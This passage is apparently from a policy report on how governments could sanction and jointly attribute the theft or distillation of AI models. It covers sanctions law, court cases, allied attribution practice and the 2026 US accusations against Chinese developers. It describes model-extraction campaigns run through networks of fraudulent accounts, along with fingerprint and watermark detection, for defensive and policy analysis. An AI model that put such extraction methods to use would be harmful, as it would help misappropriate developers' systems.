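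An intelligence agency could therefore copy a model from a Chinese data centre, match it with a stolen American one, and have the Treasury act on the result without revealing the break-in. Prosecutors would find it very difficult to use the match while keeping the break-in secret. But no outside expert would repeat the test on the sanctioned company's behalf, and few judges could spot a badly chosen threshold by themselves. The Treasury could reduce the risk of an undetected error by asking a second laboratory with security clearance to run the comparison without knowing the first result.

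### The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, deals specifically with stolen trade secrets. It requires the president to report to Congress on foreign people and companies that have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must have taken place after the act became law in January 2023 and must pose the same kind of significant threat as under the executive order. The president must then impose at least five measures on each company he identifies, unless he issues a waiver. The available measures include blocking sanctions and placement on the Entity List.

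The act is broader than the executive order in ways that could matter for stolen weights. It could cover a model that an employee carried out of the building, because it is not limited to hacking. Its "knowingly" standard also includes cases in which the company should have known. A start-up that bought an unreleased American model from an anonymous broker would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect theft.

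The first reported use of the act was in February 2026. Peter Williams, a former executive at an American defence contractor, had stolen at least eight secret hacking tools, which his employer had made for the US government and selected allies. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells such tools. The State Department sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, under the act, and the Treasury designated them under Executive Order 13694.

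The case is a useful analogy for stolen model weights because the government punished the buyer of a stolen digital file that was valuable only while it stayed secret. The government did not need a technical comparison, because Williams had pleaded guilty to selling the tools and officials could trace the buyer through his agreements and payments. Without a confession or a payment trail, officials dealing with a stolen AI model might have only a fingerprint match to connect the company with the theft.

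| Ground for sanctions | What a match between weights adds | What else the file needs |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out or helping with the theft (Executive Order 13694) | Evidence of what the thief took | Logs, servers or witnesses linking the target to the hacking |
| Receiving or using secrets stolen by hacking (Executive Order 13694) | Strong evidence of use | Proof that someone hacked the owner, and that the target knew |
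| Knowingly benefiting from a theft (Protecting American Intellectual Property Act) | Strong evidence of benefit, if the target sells or relies on the model | Proof of the theft and its date, and reasons why the target should have known |

All three grounds also require evidence of a significant threat to the United States. A fingerprint can show that a company has a powerful model, but not how the company uses it.

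### Whether weights and outputs are trade secrets

The act applies only to trade secrets, and so does the executive order's provision on receiving and using what someone else stole. The order's provision on the theft itself also covers other economic resources and, according to Just Security, might apply to distillation. Closely guarded weights should qualify as trade secrets for the same reasons as in a criminal case.

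A model's answers are much harder to fit into the definition because the developer gives them to customers, who can usually show them to anybody. The developer's terms of service may forbid customers to train a competing model on the answers, but that doesn't require customers to keep the answers secret. Just Security calls the status of outputs a "novel question" and therefore advises against relying on the act in distillation cases.

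The developers' best argument comes from a dispute over insurance prices. Compulife, a Florida company, let the public look up life insurance quotes from its database. Competitors had a hacker use a program to collect more than 43 million of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that this could be trade secret theft even though each quote was public, because someone who takes enough of the quotes has in effect taken the secret database.

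An AI developer could similarly argue that 16 million answers reveal something secret that one answer does not. But Compulife's database existed before the hacker copied it, and the copied quotes reproduced part of it. A model produces its answers on request, and a student model trained on them ends up with different weights. The developer would have to identify the secret the answers revealed, perhaps a method of reasoning it normally hides from customers. A court could accept this argument in a strong case, but ordinary answers seem unlikely to be enough.

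Commerce can avoid the problem. It needs no trade secret to list a company, only conduct contrary to national security or foreign policy interests.

### Xiaomi and the danger of a thin file

In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and other electronics, on a list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Americans would have had to stop investing in it. Unlike the Entity List, this list is open to ordinary court review, and Xiaomi sued.

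The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence, and on its founder Lei Jun's state award for builders of "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that about 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award, and that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. In March 2021 he suspended the measure because the Pentagon lacked substantial evidence that Xiaomi had military ties. Two months later, the government agreed to drop it.

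The Pentagon's facts were true, but they were also true of many companies with no connection to the army, so they were weak evidence of a connection (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Some fingerprint results have the same defect, like the similarity score behind the false accusation against Upstage. If the Treasury designated a company because of a high score without checking how unrelated models scored, a judge could overturn the designation for much the same reason.

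Companies often lose such cases when the government has more evidence. In September 2025 another judge in the same court upheld the Pentagon's decision to put the drone maker DJI on the successor to that list, although he rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments. A court can uphold an agency's decision despite some weak evidence if the rest of the file is sound. Officials with a fingerprint match should therefore record separately why the match is reliable, why they rule out innocent explanations, and what they would conclude without the match.

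### Proposals to punish distillation

In June 2026, Just Security proposed three phases of pressure. Commerce would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to the Entity List, with an exception for talks about AI safety. The president would then issue a new executive order on the misappropriation of advanced AI. The order would let the Treasury bar American cloud companies from supplying the three with computing power for training. It would also let the Treasury impose blocking sanctions on engineers, executives and operators of fake-account networks. The AI companies themselves would face blocking sanctions only if they continued the misappropriation.

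The article argues that gradual pressure gives the companies a reason to change, provided that each step comes with clear conditions for lifting it. These could include a verifiable promise to stop distilling American models, but verification would be difficult. Developers can watch for fake accounts, but a weight fingerprint cannot show whether a company's next model learned from Claude's answers, and a behavioural test might fail to distinguish new distillation from training on answers already on the internet.

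Congress has been considering a bill with similar aims, H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Despite its name, the bill is mostly about distillation. It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, by querying it in ways that evade access controls, use fraudulent credentials or break terms of use that forbid such training. Training that the owner permits is exempt.

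The bill's opening section mentions weights among the things attackers may acquire, but its original definition fits weight theft badly because someone who copies weights from a server doesn't query the model. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee later amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) describes the amended version as covering foreign entities that illicitly access the technical characteristics of American models to copy or improve on them, which could well include stealing weights.

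In the original text, the secretary of state has 180 days to assess which foreign entities have carried out extraction attacks, and must publish their names. Officials may infer the purpose of questions put to a model from their volume and pattern, their focus on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and how closely their timing follows the development of another model. None of these factors requires comparing the models themselves, but the list is open-ended, so officials could add such a comparison.

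The End-User Review Committee would then have to vote on whether to put attackers on the Entity List. The president could also block their property. Read literally, the text requires a vote only for attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 might not trigger one. The president could impose sanctions for earlier attacks as well.

FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement from a lobbying group, argues that the bill would make distillation cost more than it yields. The Congressional Budget Office, however, estimates that the bill would cost the government $35 million by 2031 and that very few additional people and entities would face penalties. Those penalties could still matter if they fell on the leading Chinese developers.

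Commerce can already hold a vote on these companies, and the president can already order sanctions. The bill would mainly add a requirement that officials investigate, name the companies they identify and vote by a deadline.

A House investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models also recommended penalties. The House Select Committee on China announced the final report with the Committee on Homeland Security on 20 November, in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report, published by the Committee on Homeland Security, concludes that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. One of its five groups of recommendations, "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", takes up about a page, compared with about five pages on sharing threat information and strengthening defences.

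### Retaliation and the users of open models

China has already retaliated against measures milder than blocking sanctions. After the United States expanded a list of alleged Chinese military companies in 2026, China's commerce ministry barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) lists them, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Just Security considers wider mineral controls Beijing's most powerful response, because the United States has very little domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths. It sensibly recommends contingency plans and a focus on documented conduct, but Beijing may retaliate however carefully Washington words its reasons.

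Sanctions could also hurt Americans who rely on Chinese models with published weights. House investigators obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of Cursor, and found that such models were widely used across the American economy. If Commerce added a developer to the Entity List, these companies could generally keep using its models. Blocking sanctions would bar them from paying the developer for access or support, but it is less clear whether they could keep using weights they had already downloaded.

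A ruling about cryptocurrency software may help people who use a sanctioned developer's published model weights. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the Treasury could not block some of the software behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, because nobody owned or controlled that software any more. In practice, developers can't control weights after publishing them either. But a developer may still hold copyright and set licence terms, so a court might treat weights differently. The Treasury could settle the matter for most users by issuing a general licence to keep running existing copies.

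If the Treasury did forbid such use, companies would need to know which of their products contained a sanctioned developer's model. A weight fingerprint would suit this well, because the original weights would be public and a company could test its suppliers' models against them. Customers can easily be unaware of a model's origin. Cursor, for example, did not mention Kimi when it announced Composer 2.

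Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the government should punish companies for industrial-scale fraud and not for distillation itself, which every AI developer uses. This distinction gives officials something they can prove from account records, and it would be fairer to the many developers who train on model outputs with permission. Fedasiuk also expects a crackdown to slow Chinese progress without stopping it, because Chinese developers do serious research of their own.

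### What the government had imposed by December 2026

As of early December 2026, neither Commerce nor the Treasury appears to have listed or designated any company for distilling an American model or stealing its weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, citing "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. H.R. 8283 does not seem to have become law either. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass the bill and put the Chinese developers on the Entity List.

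Diplomatic concerns, as well as a lack of evidence, were an obstacle to listing. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies the year before, but the administration had held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, so the approval did not depend on proving distillation, and even conclusive fingerprint evidence would not have removed the diplomatic objection.

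The government had taken some narrower steps. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). In November Commerce listed seven companies, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Bot Mutiny, citing news reports, identifies as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The security agencies had accused Alibaba of distillation two months earlier, but Commerce listed Apex over the risk of chip diversion. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

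Since 19 November, Commerce has limited Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres by requiring licences. This was the broadest new restriction, and it did not depend on accusing any particular company of theft. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that losing such access entirely could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from six months to a year or more.

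## Joint attribution with allied governments

The United States can list or sanction a Chinese company on its own, but for a joint attribution it must persuade other governments to make the accusation too. The main benefit is credibility. When a government cannot publish its evidence, outsiders have to take its word, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions* argues that a coalition helps make the accusation more believable.

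### How governments agree on an accusation

The lead state is usually the victim or the government with the best intelligence. Its agencies reach a judgement, then decide what they can show each partner. A close intelligence partner may see intercepted messages, while others get a summary that leaves out the sources. Each partner's agencies judge the case, compare it with what they have seen on their own networks, and advise ministers on whether to join. Diplomats negotiate the wording and the date. A partner that accepts only part of the case may endorse just that part.

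*Re-ordering accountability* (2026) identifies twenty joint attributions between 2015 and 2025 and sorts them into four forms: synchronised national statements, endorsements by an alliance or regional body, joint technical advisories, and joint packages of action. Endorsements are the most common, but technical advisories are becoming more frequent. An advisory would suit fingerprint evidence best, because it has room to describe the test and give its threshold and error rate.

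More governments may support an accusation than have checked it. In December 2017 the United States, Britain and Australia blamed North Korea for WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and demanded ransoms. Kenny's *Case Studies in the Attribution of Cyber Operations to a State* lists New Zealand, Denmark and Japan separately, as supporters. Rupp and Paulus's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (2023) notes that a state may support another's accusation with or without its own assessment.

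### The Microsoft Exchange statements of July 2021

In early 2021 hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server program, to break into computer networks around the world. On 19 July the United States and many allies issued statements that differed on how far to blame the Chinese state for the attacks.

The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) expressed "a high degree of confidence" that the hackers were affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The same day, the Justice Department announced the APT40 charges, which concerned a different campaign.

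Britain gave a separate confidence level for each claim in its attribution. According to the UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible for a pervasive pattern*, its National Cyber Security Centre was "almost certain" that a Chinese state-backed group had started and exploited the Exchange break-ins. The centre thought it "highly likely" that HAFNIUM, the group it named, was associated with the Chinese state. It was almost certain that another group, APT31, was connected to the state, but thought it only "likely" that the group's members were contractors working directly for the ministry.

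The EU assessed only that the hackers had operated "from the territory of China", and urged the Chinese authorities to investigate and stop them. The declaration left open the possibility that private criminals were responsible. Norway later joined it, and the Norwegian government's *EU-erklæring om Kina* (2021) reproduces the English text. In *Borrell statement / malicious cyber activities from China*, Bütikofer, speaking for the Greens in the European Parliament, called it "deplorable" that the EU's foreign policy chief could not agree with Washington on whom to blame.

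Soesanto writes in *The 19th of July* that Washington had coordinated the day's statements only "to a degree". Even the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, could not agree to denounce China's use of criminal contract hackers. Most European governments said little about APT40, which had not been very active in Europe, while Japan published its own assessment of the group. That week, the Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes This Attribution of Chinese Hacking Different* (2021) warned that such differences could weaken the response. These differences also suggest that governments speak most firmly about hackers who have attacked them, so an ally with no leading AI developer may be slow to join an accusation over a stolen American model.

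### The Czech accusation against APT31

On 28 May 2025 the Czech government blamed China for a hacking campaign that had targeted an unclassified network of the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. Three intelligence services and NÚKIB, the national cybersecurity agency, had jointly investigated it. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Government of the Czech Republic* claims "a high degree of certainty" that APT31 was responsible.

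NÚKIB's *The Czech Government Has Publicly Attributed Cyberattacks to China* says the findings "clearly indicate" that China was behind the campaign, "most likely" through APT31. The agency seems to have been surer of the state than of the group. The reverse is more common, but this makes sense if the evidence fits several groups that all work for the same government.

Czech officials shared information with partners in the EU and NATO, and with others in the Indo-Pacific through their cyber attachés. After what NÚKIB calls "intensive consultations", the EU and NATO issued statements of solidarity, but neither announced a finding of its own. NATO's *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025) recognises that the Czech government "has attributed the responsibility" to China. The EU's statement, which Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Cyber* (2025) reproduces, uses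 the phrase "Czechia determined".

An ally can agree to wording like this without repeating the investigation. If the United States accused China of stealing a model, it could probably get this kind of support from allies more easily than independent findings.

### What "likely" and "almost certain" mean

Intelligence agencies attach numerical ranges to their probability words. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, and British analysts use a scale called the probability yardstick. The British ranges are approximate and leave gaps between most of the terms.

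| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

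A confidence level, unlike a probability word, describes how good the sources and reasoning behind a judgement are. Under the American directive, analysts should not combine the two in one sentence. The White House's "high degree of confidence" therefore has no percentage to compare with Britain's "almost certain", which means about 95 per cent or more, so readers cannot tell from the two statements which government was surer.

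To choose one of these words for a fingerprint match, an analyst needs the probability that the match is correct, not the p-value. In the earlier example of screening 500 models, that probability was about 66 per cent for the test with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which is "likely" on both scales. It was about 15 per cent for Stemma, the multiple-choice test, so an American analyst would have to call it "very unlikely" that the matching model was the copy, even though the laboratory had reported a match.

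A full accusation needs several such words. The next table grades the invented accusation whose overall probability was about 0.50. Each row shows the probability that its claim and all the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Probability | American term | British term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect model derives from the victim's | 99.9% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| Someone took the weights without permission | 90% | Very likely | Highly likely |
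| The accused company was the thief | 72% | Likely | Likely |
| The state directed the theft | 50% | Roughly even chance | None (falls in a gap) |

A joint statement would be badly misleading if it called the whole accusation "almost certain" based only on the first row. Separate grades, like the British ones in 2021, would avoid this and would also let a cautious partner endorse the first two rows without commenting on the rest.

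Verbal probability terms are too coarse to convey how strong fingerprint evidence is. "Almost certain" covers both a finding with a 4 per cent chance of being wrong and one with a one-in-a-million chance, so partners would need the underlying figures. Confidence could also be low despite a high calculated probability, for example if only one laboratory had ever used the test.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

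In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on when a state is responsible for someone's conduct. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily.

A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence services, even when officials exceed their orders. If officers of China's Ministry of State Security copy an American model's weights, China has committed the act.

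A state is also responsible for the conduct of a company to which its law delegates governmental authority, such as a firm that runs a prison, but only while the company is exercising that authority. Training and selling AI models would not normally count as exercising governmental authority, even if the developer has many government customers.

For other companies, the state must have instructed, directed or controlled the conduct. The International Court of Justice interpreted this strictly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because the evidence did not show that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. State ownership of a company is not enough by itself either. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist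 intelligence work, but that general duty is hardly an instruction to steal a particular model.

Finally, a state can later acknowledge and adopt an act as its own. The same court found in 1980 that Iran had done this when its leaders endorsed the militants' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran and decided to prolong it. A ministry that quietly used a stolen model would probably not meet this test, because it would not have acknowledged the theft. If a contractor stole a model on its own initiative and later sold it to the Chinese government, the theft might therefore not count as China's act.

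Knowing about a theft, or tolerating it, does not meet any of these tests. In 2021 the White House complained that contract hackers for Chinese intelligence also carried out "unsanctioned" operations for their own profit. By that description, the state had not ordered those operations. The September 2026 advisory on distillation alleges likely government awareness, which would not meet the tests either.

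A state may breach a separate duty if it knowingly lets people use its territory to harm other states. The International Court of Justice recognised this duty in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters. UN members have endorsed a similar voluntary norm for cyberspace, but governments disagree about whether the legal duty applies there. The EU's 2021 wording fits a complaint of this kind well, because the EU asked China to act against hackers on its territory without claiming that China had sent them.

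Legal responsibility also requires a breach of an international obligation, and international law has no general ban on spying. Britain has instead invoked China's promises, made to Britain in 2015 and through the G20, not to conduct or support online theft of trade secrets. Stealing weights to help a Chinese company compete would break such a promise. It is less clear that distillation would, because a model's answers may not be trade secrets.

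Governments can make a political accusation without meeting any of these legal tests, and phrases like "affiliated with" and "state-backed" leave open whether the state is legally responsible. The tests matter if a government claims that China broke international law or takes countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal responses to another state's illegal act.

### Whether accusers must show their evidence

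In 2015 a UN group of government experts, with members from the United States, Russia and China, agreed that accusations that states committed wrongful acts "should be substantiated". It added that signs that an operation came from a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state. A later group repeated both points in 2021. Neither group explained how much evidence an accuser should produce, or whether the accuser must make it public.

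The American and British governments maintain that international law does not oblige them to publish the evidence behind an attribution. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, took this position in 2016, and Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, did so in 2018. The United States has sometimes attributed attacks without publishing evidence. When US agencies blamed Russia in October 2016 for hacking the Democratic National Committee, their joint statement gave none, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*.

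Rupp and Paulus studied 164 public attributions by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan. Only some mentioned evidence, and only a few gave a level of confidence or likelihood. Governments have reasons to withhold evidence, because publishing it can expose their sources, teach hackers how to avoid detection and raise expectations for the next case. But Rupp and Paulus also see some movement toward disclosure. They report that the United States, in its 2021 submission to the UN, said attributions should, where feasible, include enough evidence for others to cross-check them.

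EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency". For a fingerprint match with published weights, that could include disclosing the method, the error rate and the exact version of the suspect model. None of these reveals an intelligence source, though a government might want to withhold a secret prompt it planned to use again.

### EU cyber sanctions

Since 2019 the EU has been able to sanction people and organisations responsible for serious cyber attacks. It can freeze their assets, forbid Europeans to give them money, and ban the people from travelling to the EU. The rules mainly cover attacks on the EU and its members. They also allow sanctions over attacks on other states, but officials would have to argue that a theft from a private American company counts as an attack on the United States.

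The seriousness of an attack depends partly on the nature of the stolen data and the economic benefit to the attacker. A match between weights could help establish both by showing what the thief took and that a company was using it. It would be harder to argue that a cyber attack had taken place if an employee had carried the weights out on a drive or a company had distilled the model through fake accounts.

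A member state or the EU's foreign policy chief proposes a name for the EU sanctions list, and the member governments must approve it unanimously. One government with close ties to Beijing can therefore block a listing that all the others support. EU foreign policy statements also require unanimity, and in 2021 Hungary blocked one that criticised China over Hong Kong.

The EU can sanction hackers without accusing their government. Its first cyber sanctions, in July 2020, named two Chinese men and a company in Tianjin over APT10's attacks on IT service providers. One of the men was Zhang Shilong, whom American prosecutors had charged in 2018. Under EU rules, such a listing is separate from attributing responsibility to a state, which each member government decides for itself.

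People on the EU's sanctions list can challenge their listing in the EU's courts, which require it to have a sufficiently solid factual basis. A test that the court's own expert could repeat on public files would be easier to defend than an intelligence summary.

### What partners could check for themselves

In most hacking cases, an ally has to rely on evidence that the lead state collected. But if the suspect company has published its model's weights, the ally can download the model and test it without seeing any intelligence. The ally, a university or a sceptical journalist could also do this after the announcement.

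The ally also needs something from the victim to compare, and the most reliable method, the permutation test, requires the victim's full weights. An American developer whose model had just been stolen would be reluctant to send copies to several foreign governments. It could invite allied examiners to run the test on an isolated computer in its own office, but it might still worry about helping competitors. France has Mistral, for example, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials attribute some of their alarm about AI to the rapid rise of Japanese as well as Chinese models.

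The developer could instead share a compact fingerprint, such as the 4,096 numbers that *SELF* calculates, which nobody could use to rebuild the model. The partner would calculate the same numbers for the suspect model and compare the two lists. But a dishonest accuser could calculate the list from the suspect model's published weights and claim that it came from the victim's. Partners should therefore ask for proof that the victim recorded its fingerprint before the suspect model appeared.

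Secret prompts raise a similar difficulty, because the owner has to reveal them to let a partner use them. The owner could limit the damage from a leak by giving each partner different prompts. If it had planted 30 in its model, each with a random eight-digit answer, it could give three to each of ten partners. Three correct answers would be enough to rule out coincidence, and a leak from one partner would leave 27 prompts secret. The partners could run the accused company's published model on their own computers, so the company would not see the prompts.

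Repeating a test can expose a mislabelled file or an invented result, but it does not correct a flaw in the method. If a threshold is too low, ten laboratories using it will all get the same false match. At least one partner government should use a different method, or use the same method to score unrelated models that it chooses itself.

Independent researchers could also make it easier for governments to attribute a theft publicly. Rupp and Paulus observe that citing a private company's findings can reduce the pressure on a government to disclose its own intelligence. Kenny records that in the WannaCry case, the security company Symantec also judged it highly likely that the Lazarus Group, the hackers whom the governments linked to North Korea, was responsible. Citing a university's fingerprint test could reduce the same pressure in a case about stolen weights.

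An ally may be convinced that a model is stolen and still not say so publicly. Its manufacturers may need Chinese minerals or customers, and its software companies may depend on the accused developer's free models. A test that anyone can repeat at least makes it harder for the ally to blame its silence on a lack of proof of copying.

### The State Department cable on distillation

On 24 April 2026 the US State Department told its diplomats around the world to raise "adversaries' extraction and distillation of US AI models" with foreign governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report. The cable's stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using distilled models and to prepare for possible further steps. The department sent its diplomats a separate message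 to raise with Beijing, a few weeks before President Trump was due to visit.

China's embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless. DeepSeek did not immediately comment, but it had previously said that its V3 model used data collected from the web and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI.

The reported parts of the cable do not allege that anyone copied weights, and they claim that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". So an ally could not check the accusation by fingerprinting DeepSeek's published weights. It would need the American developers' account, payment and usage records, which contain information about the developers' customers and defences.

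By early December 2026, no allied government appears to have publicly endorsed the accusation. Only American security agencies put their names to the September advisory. The Five Eyes issued a joint warning about AI in June, but according to Axios, it concerned the approach of AI systems that could cripple governments and businesses. Many Western and some Asian governments had banned their officials from using DeepSeek, according to Dawn, but they cited data privacy, so they did not have to decide how DeepSeek had trained its models.

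## The 2026 American accusations against Chinese AI companies

Between February and September 2026, American developers and officials repeatedly accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models. Almost all the evidence they disclosed came from watching how the companies used those models. Only Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly claimed to have found traces in the Chinese models themselves, and he did not say what they were.

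### The February disclosures

Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to a model. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

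Anthropic gave a much fuller account on 23 February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

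Because of this mixing, Anthropic could not assume that all requests from one network came from one company. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, the servers involved and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same users. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to particular researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

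Metadata that matches a company's own researchers is strong evidence of who sent the requests. The 24-hour switch to a new model is much weaker evidence, since many honest customers also want the newest one. Outsiders cannot check either point, because Anthropic did not publish the records. Anthropic is also not a neutral source, since it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China.

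The prompts are better evidence of purpose. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces training material for a reasoning model. Others asked for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Probably few customers would want thousands of these, other than a developer training a model for the Chinese market.

Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek. That many good answers could still make a real difference in fine-tuning, which follows a large model's main training and uses far less data than the trillions of tokens used there. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples.

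OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security, Google's threat researchers found that attempts to distil its Gemini models had increased over the previous year. Lawfare mentions one attack involving 100,000 queries.

### The April memo

In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, also accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models. The passage that Lawfare quotes closely resembles the developers' earlier reports and contains no separate evidence.

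Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios also promised to share intelligence on the campaigns with American companies. This suggests that the government had, or expected to get, information the developers lacked. The next day, the State Department named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in its cable to diplomats.

By July Anthropic had accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. The evidence again came from account records.

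### Bessent's watermarks

On 21 July Bessent told Fox Business that the government was finding "watermarks of our US large language models" on many Chinese models and would look into the matter "in the coming days or week" (The Standard, *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*). He also threatened sanctions in the interview. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) noted that Moonshot had launched a powerful new model, Kimi K3, only days before.

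In the reported remarks, Bessent did not name the models, the watermarks or whoever had found them. By early December, apparently nobody in the government had described or published the watermarks, and no American developer had confirmed the finding. The claim could be true, but it therefore remains an assertion.

He may have meant a real watermark in a model's text. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) links to a company post entitled "How Claude's text watermark works", though Anthropic may have introduced that mark after July. Such a mark can survive distillation faintly, and an examiner can measure it. Suppose the teacher's developer uses a secret key to split the possible next words into two equal halves at each step, then nudges the model towards one of them. Ordinary text takes about half its words from the favoured half. If a student model takes 5,200 of 10,000 words from it,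 the excess over 5,000 is

(5,200 − 5,000) / √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4 standard deviations

Unmarked text would reach that level about 3 times in 100,000, if each word falls in the favoured half independently of the others. These numbers are invented, but the government could publish real ones without revealing the key, and could let an independent laboratory repeat the test.

Bessent may also have been speaking loosely. Kimi K3, for example, has called itself Claude, and a Treasury secretary might describe that as a watermark, though it is much weaker evidence than an actual watermark.

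Even a real watermark would show only that a model had learned from marked text, not that the developer had collected the text through fake accounts. The developer could have gotten it from the web or from a reseller.

### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, to develop Kimi K3. He wrote that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" that let it switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Anthropic could probably have seen the switching in its own records, but the information about an internal platform sounds more like it came from an informant or an intelligence agency.

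Kratsios also presented no evidence that Fable's answers had ended up in K3, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Bloomberg the same day that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT. Brockman was more cautious than Kratsios but did not contradict him, since he was not talking about Claude.

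Several AI researchers called the accusations "political" and "reckless". Some objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, which is relevant to whether distillation is theft but not to whether Moonshot used distillation.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made a more specific objection about timing. He wrote that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." His next line, about a Guinness World Record, makes clear that he was being sarcastic; it is quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

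Xian's dates are incomplete. Anthropic first released Fable on 9 June, suspended access for everyone on 12 June, and restored it on 1 July. It suspended access because a new export control barred foreign nationals and the company could not immediately check users' nationality. Moonshot therefore had 36 days between Fable's first release and K3's launch, but Fable was publicly available for only about 17 of them.

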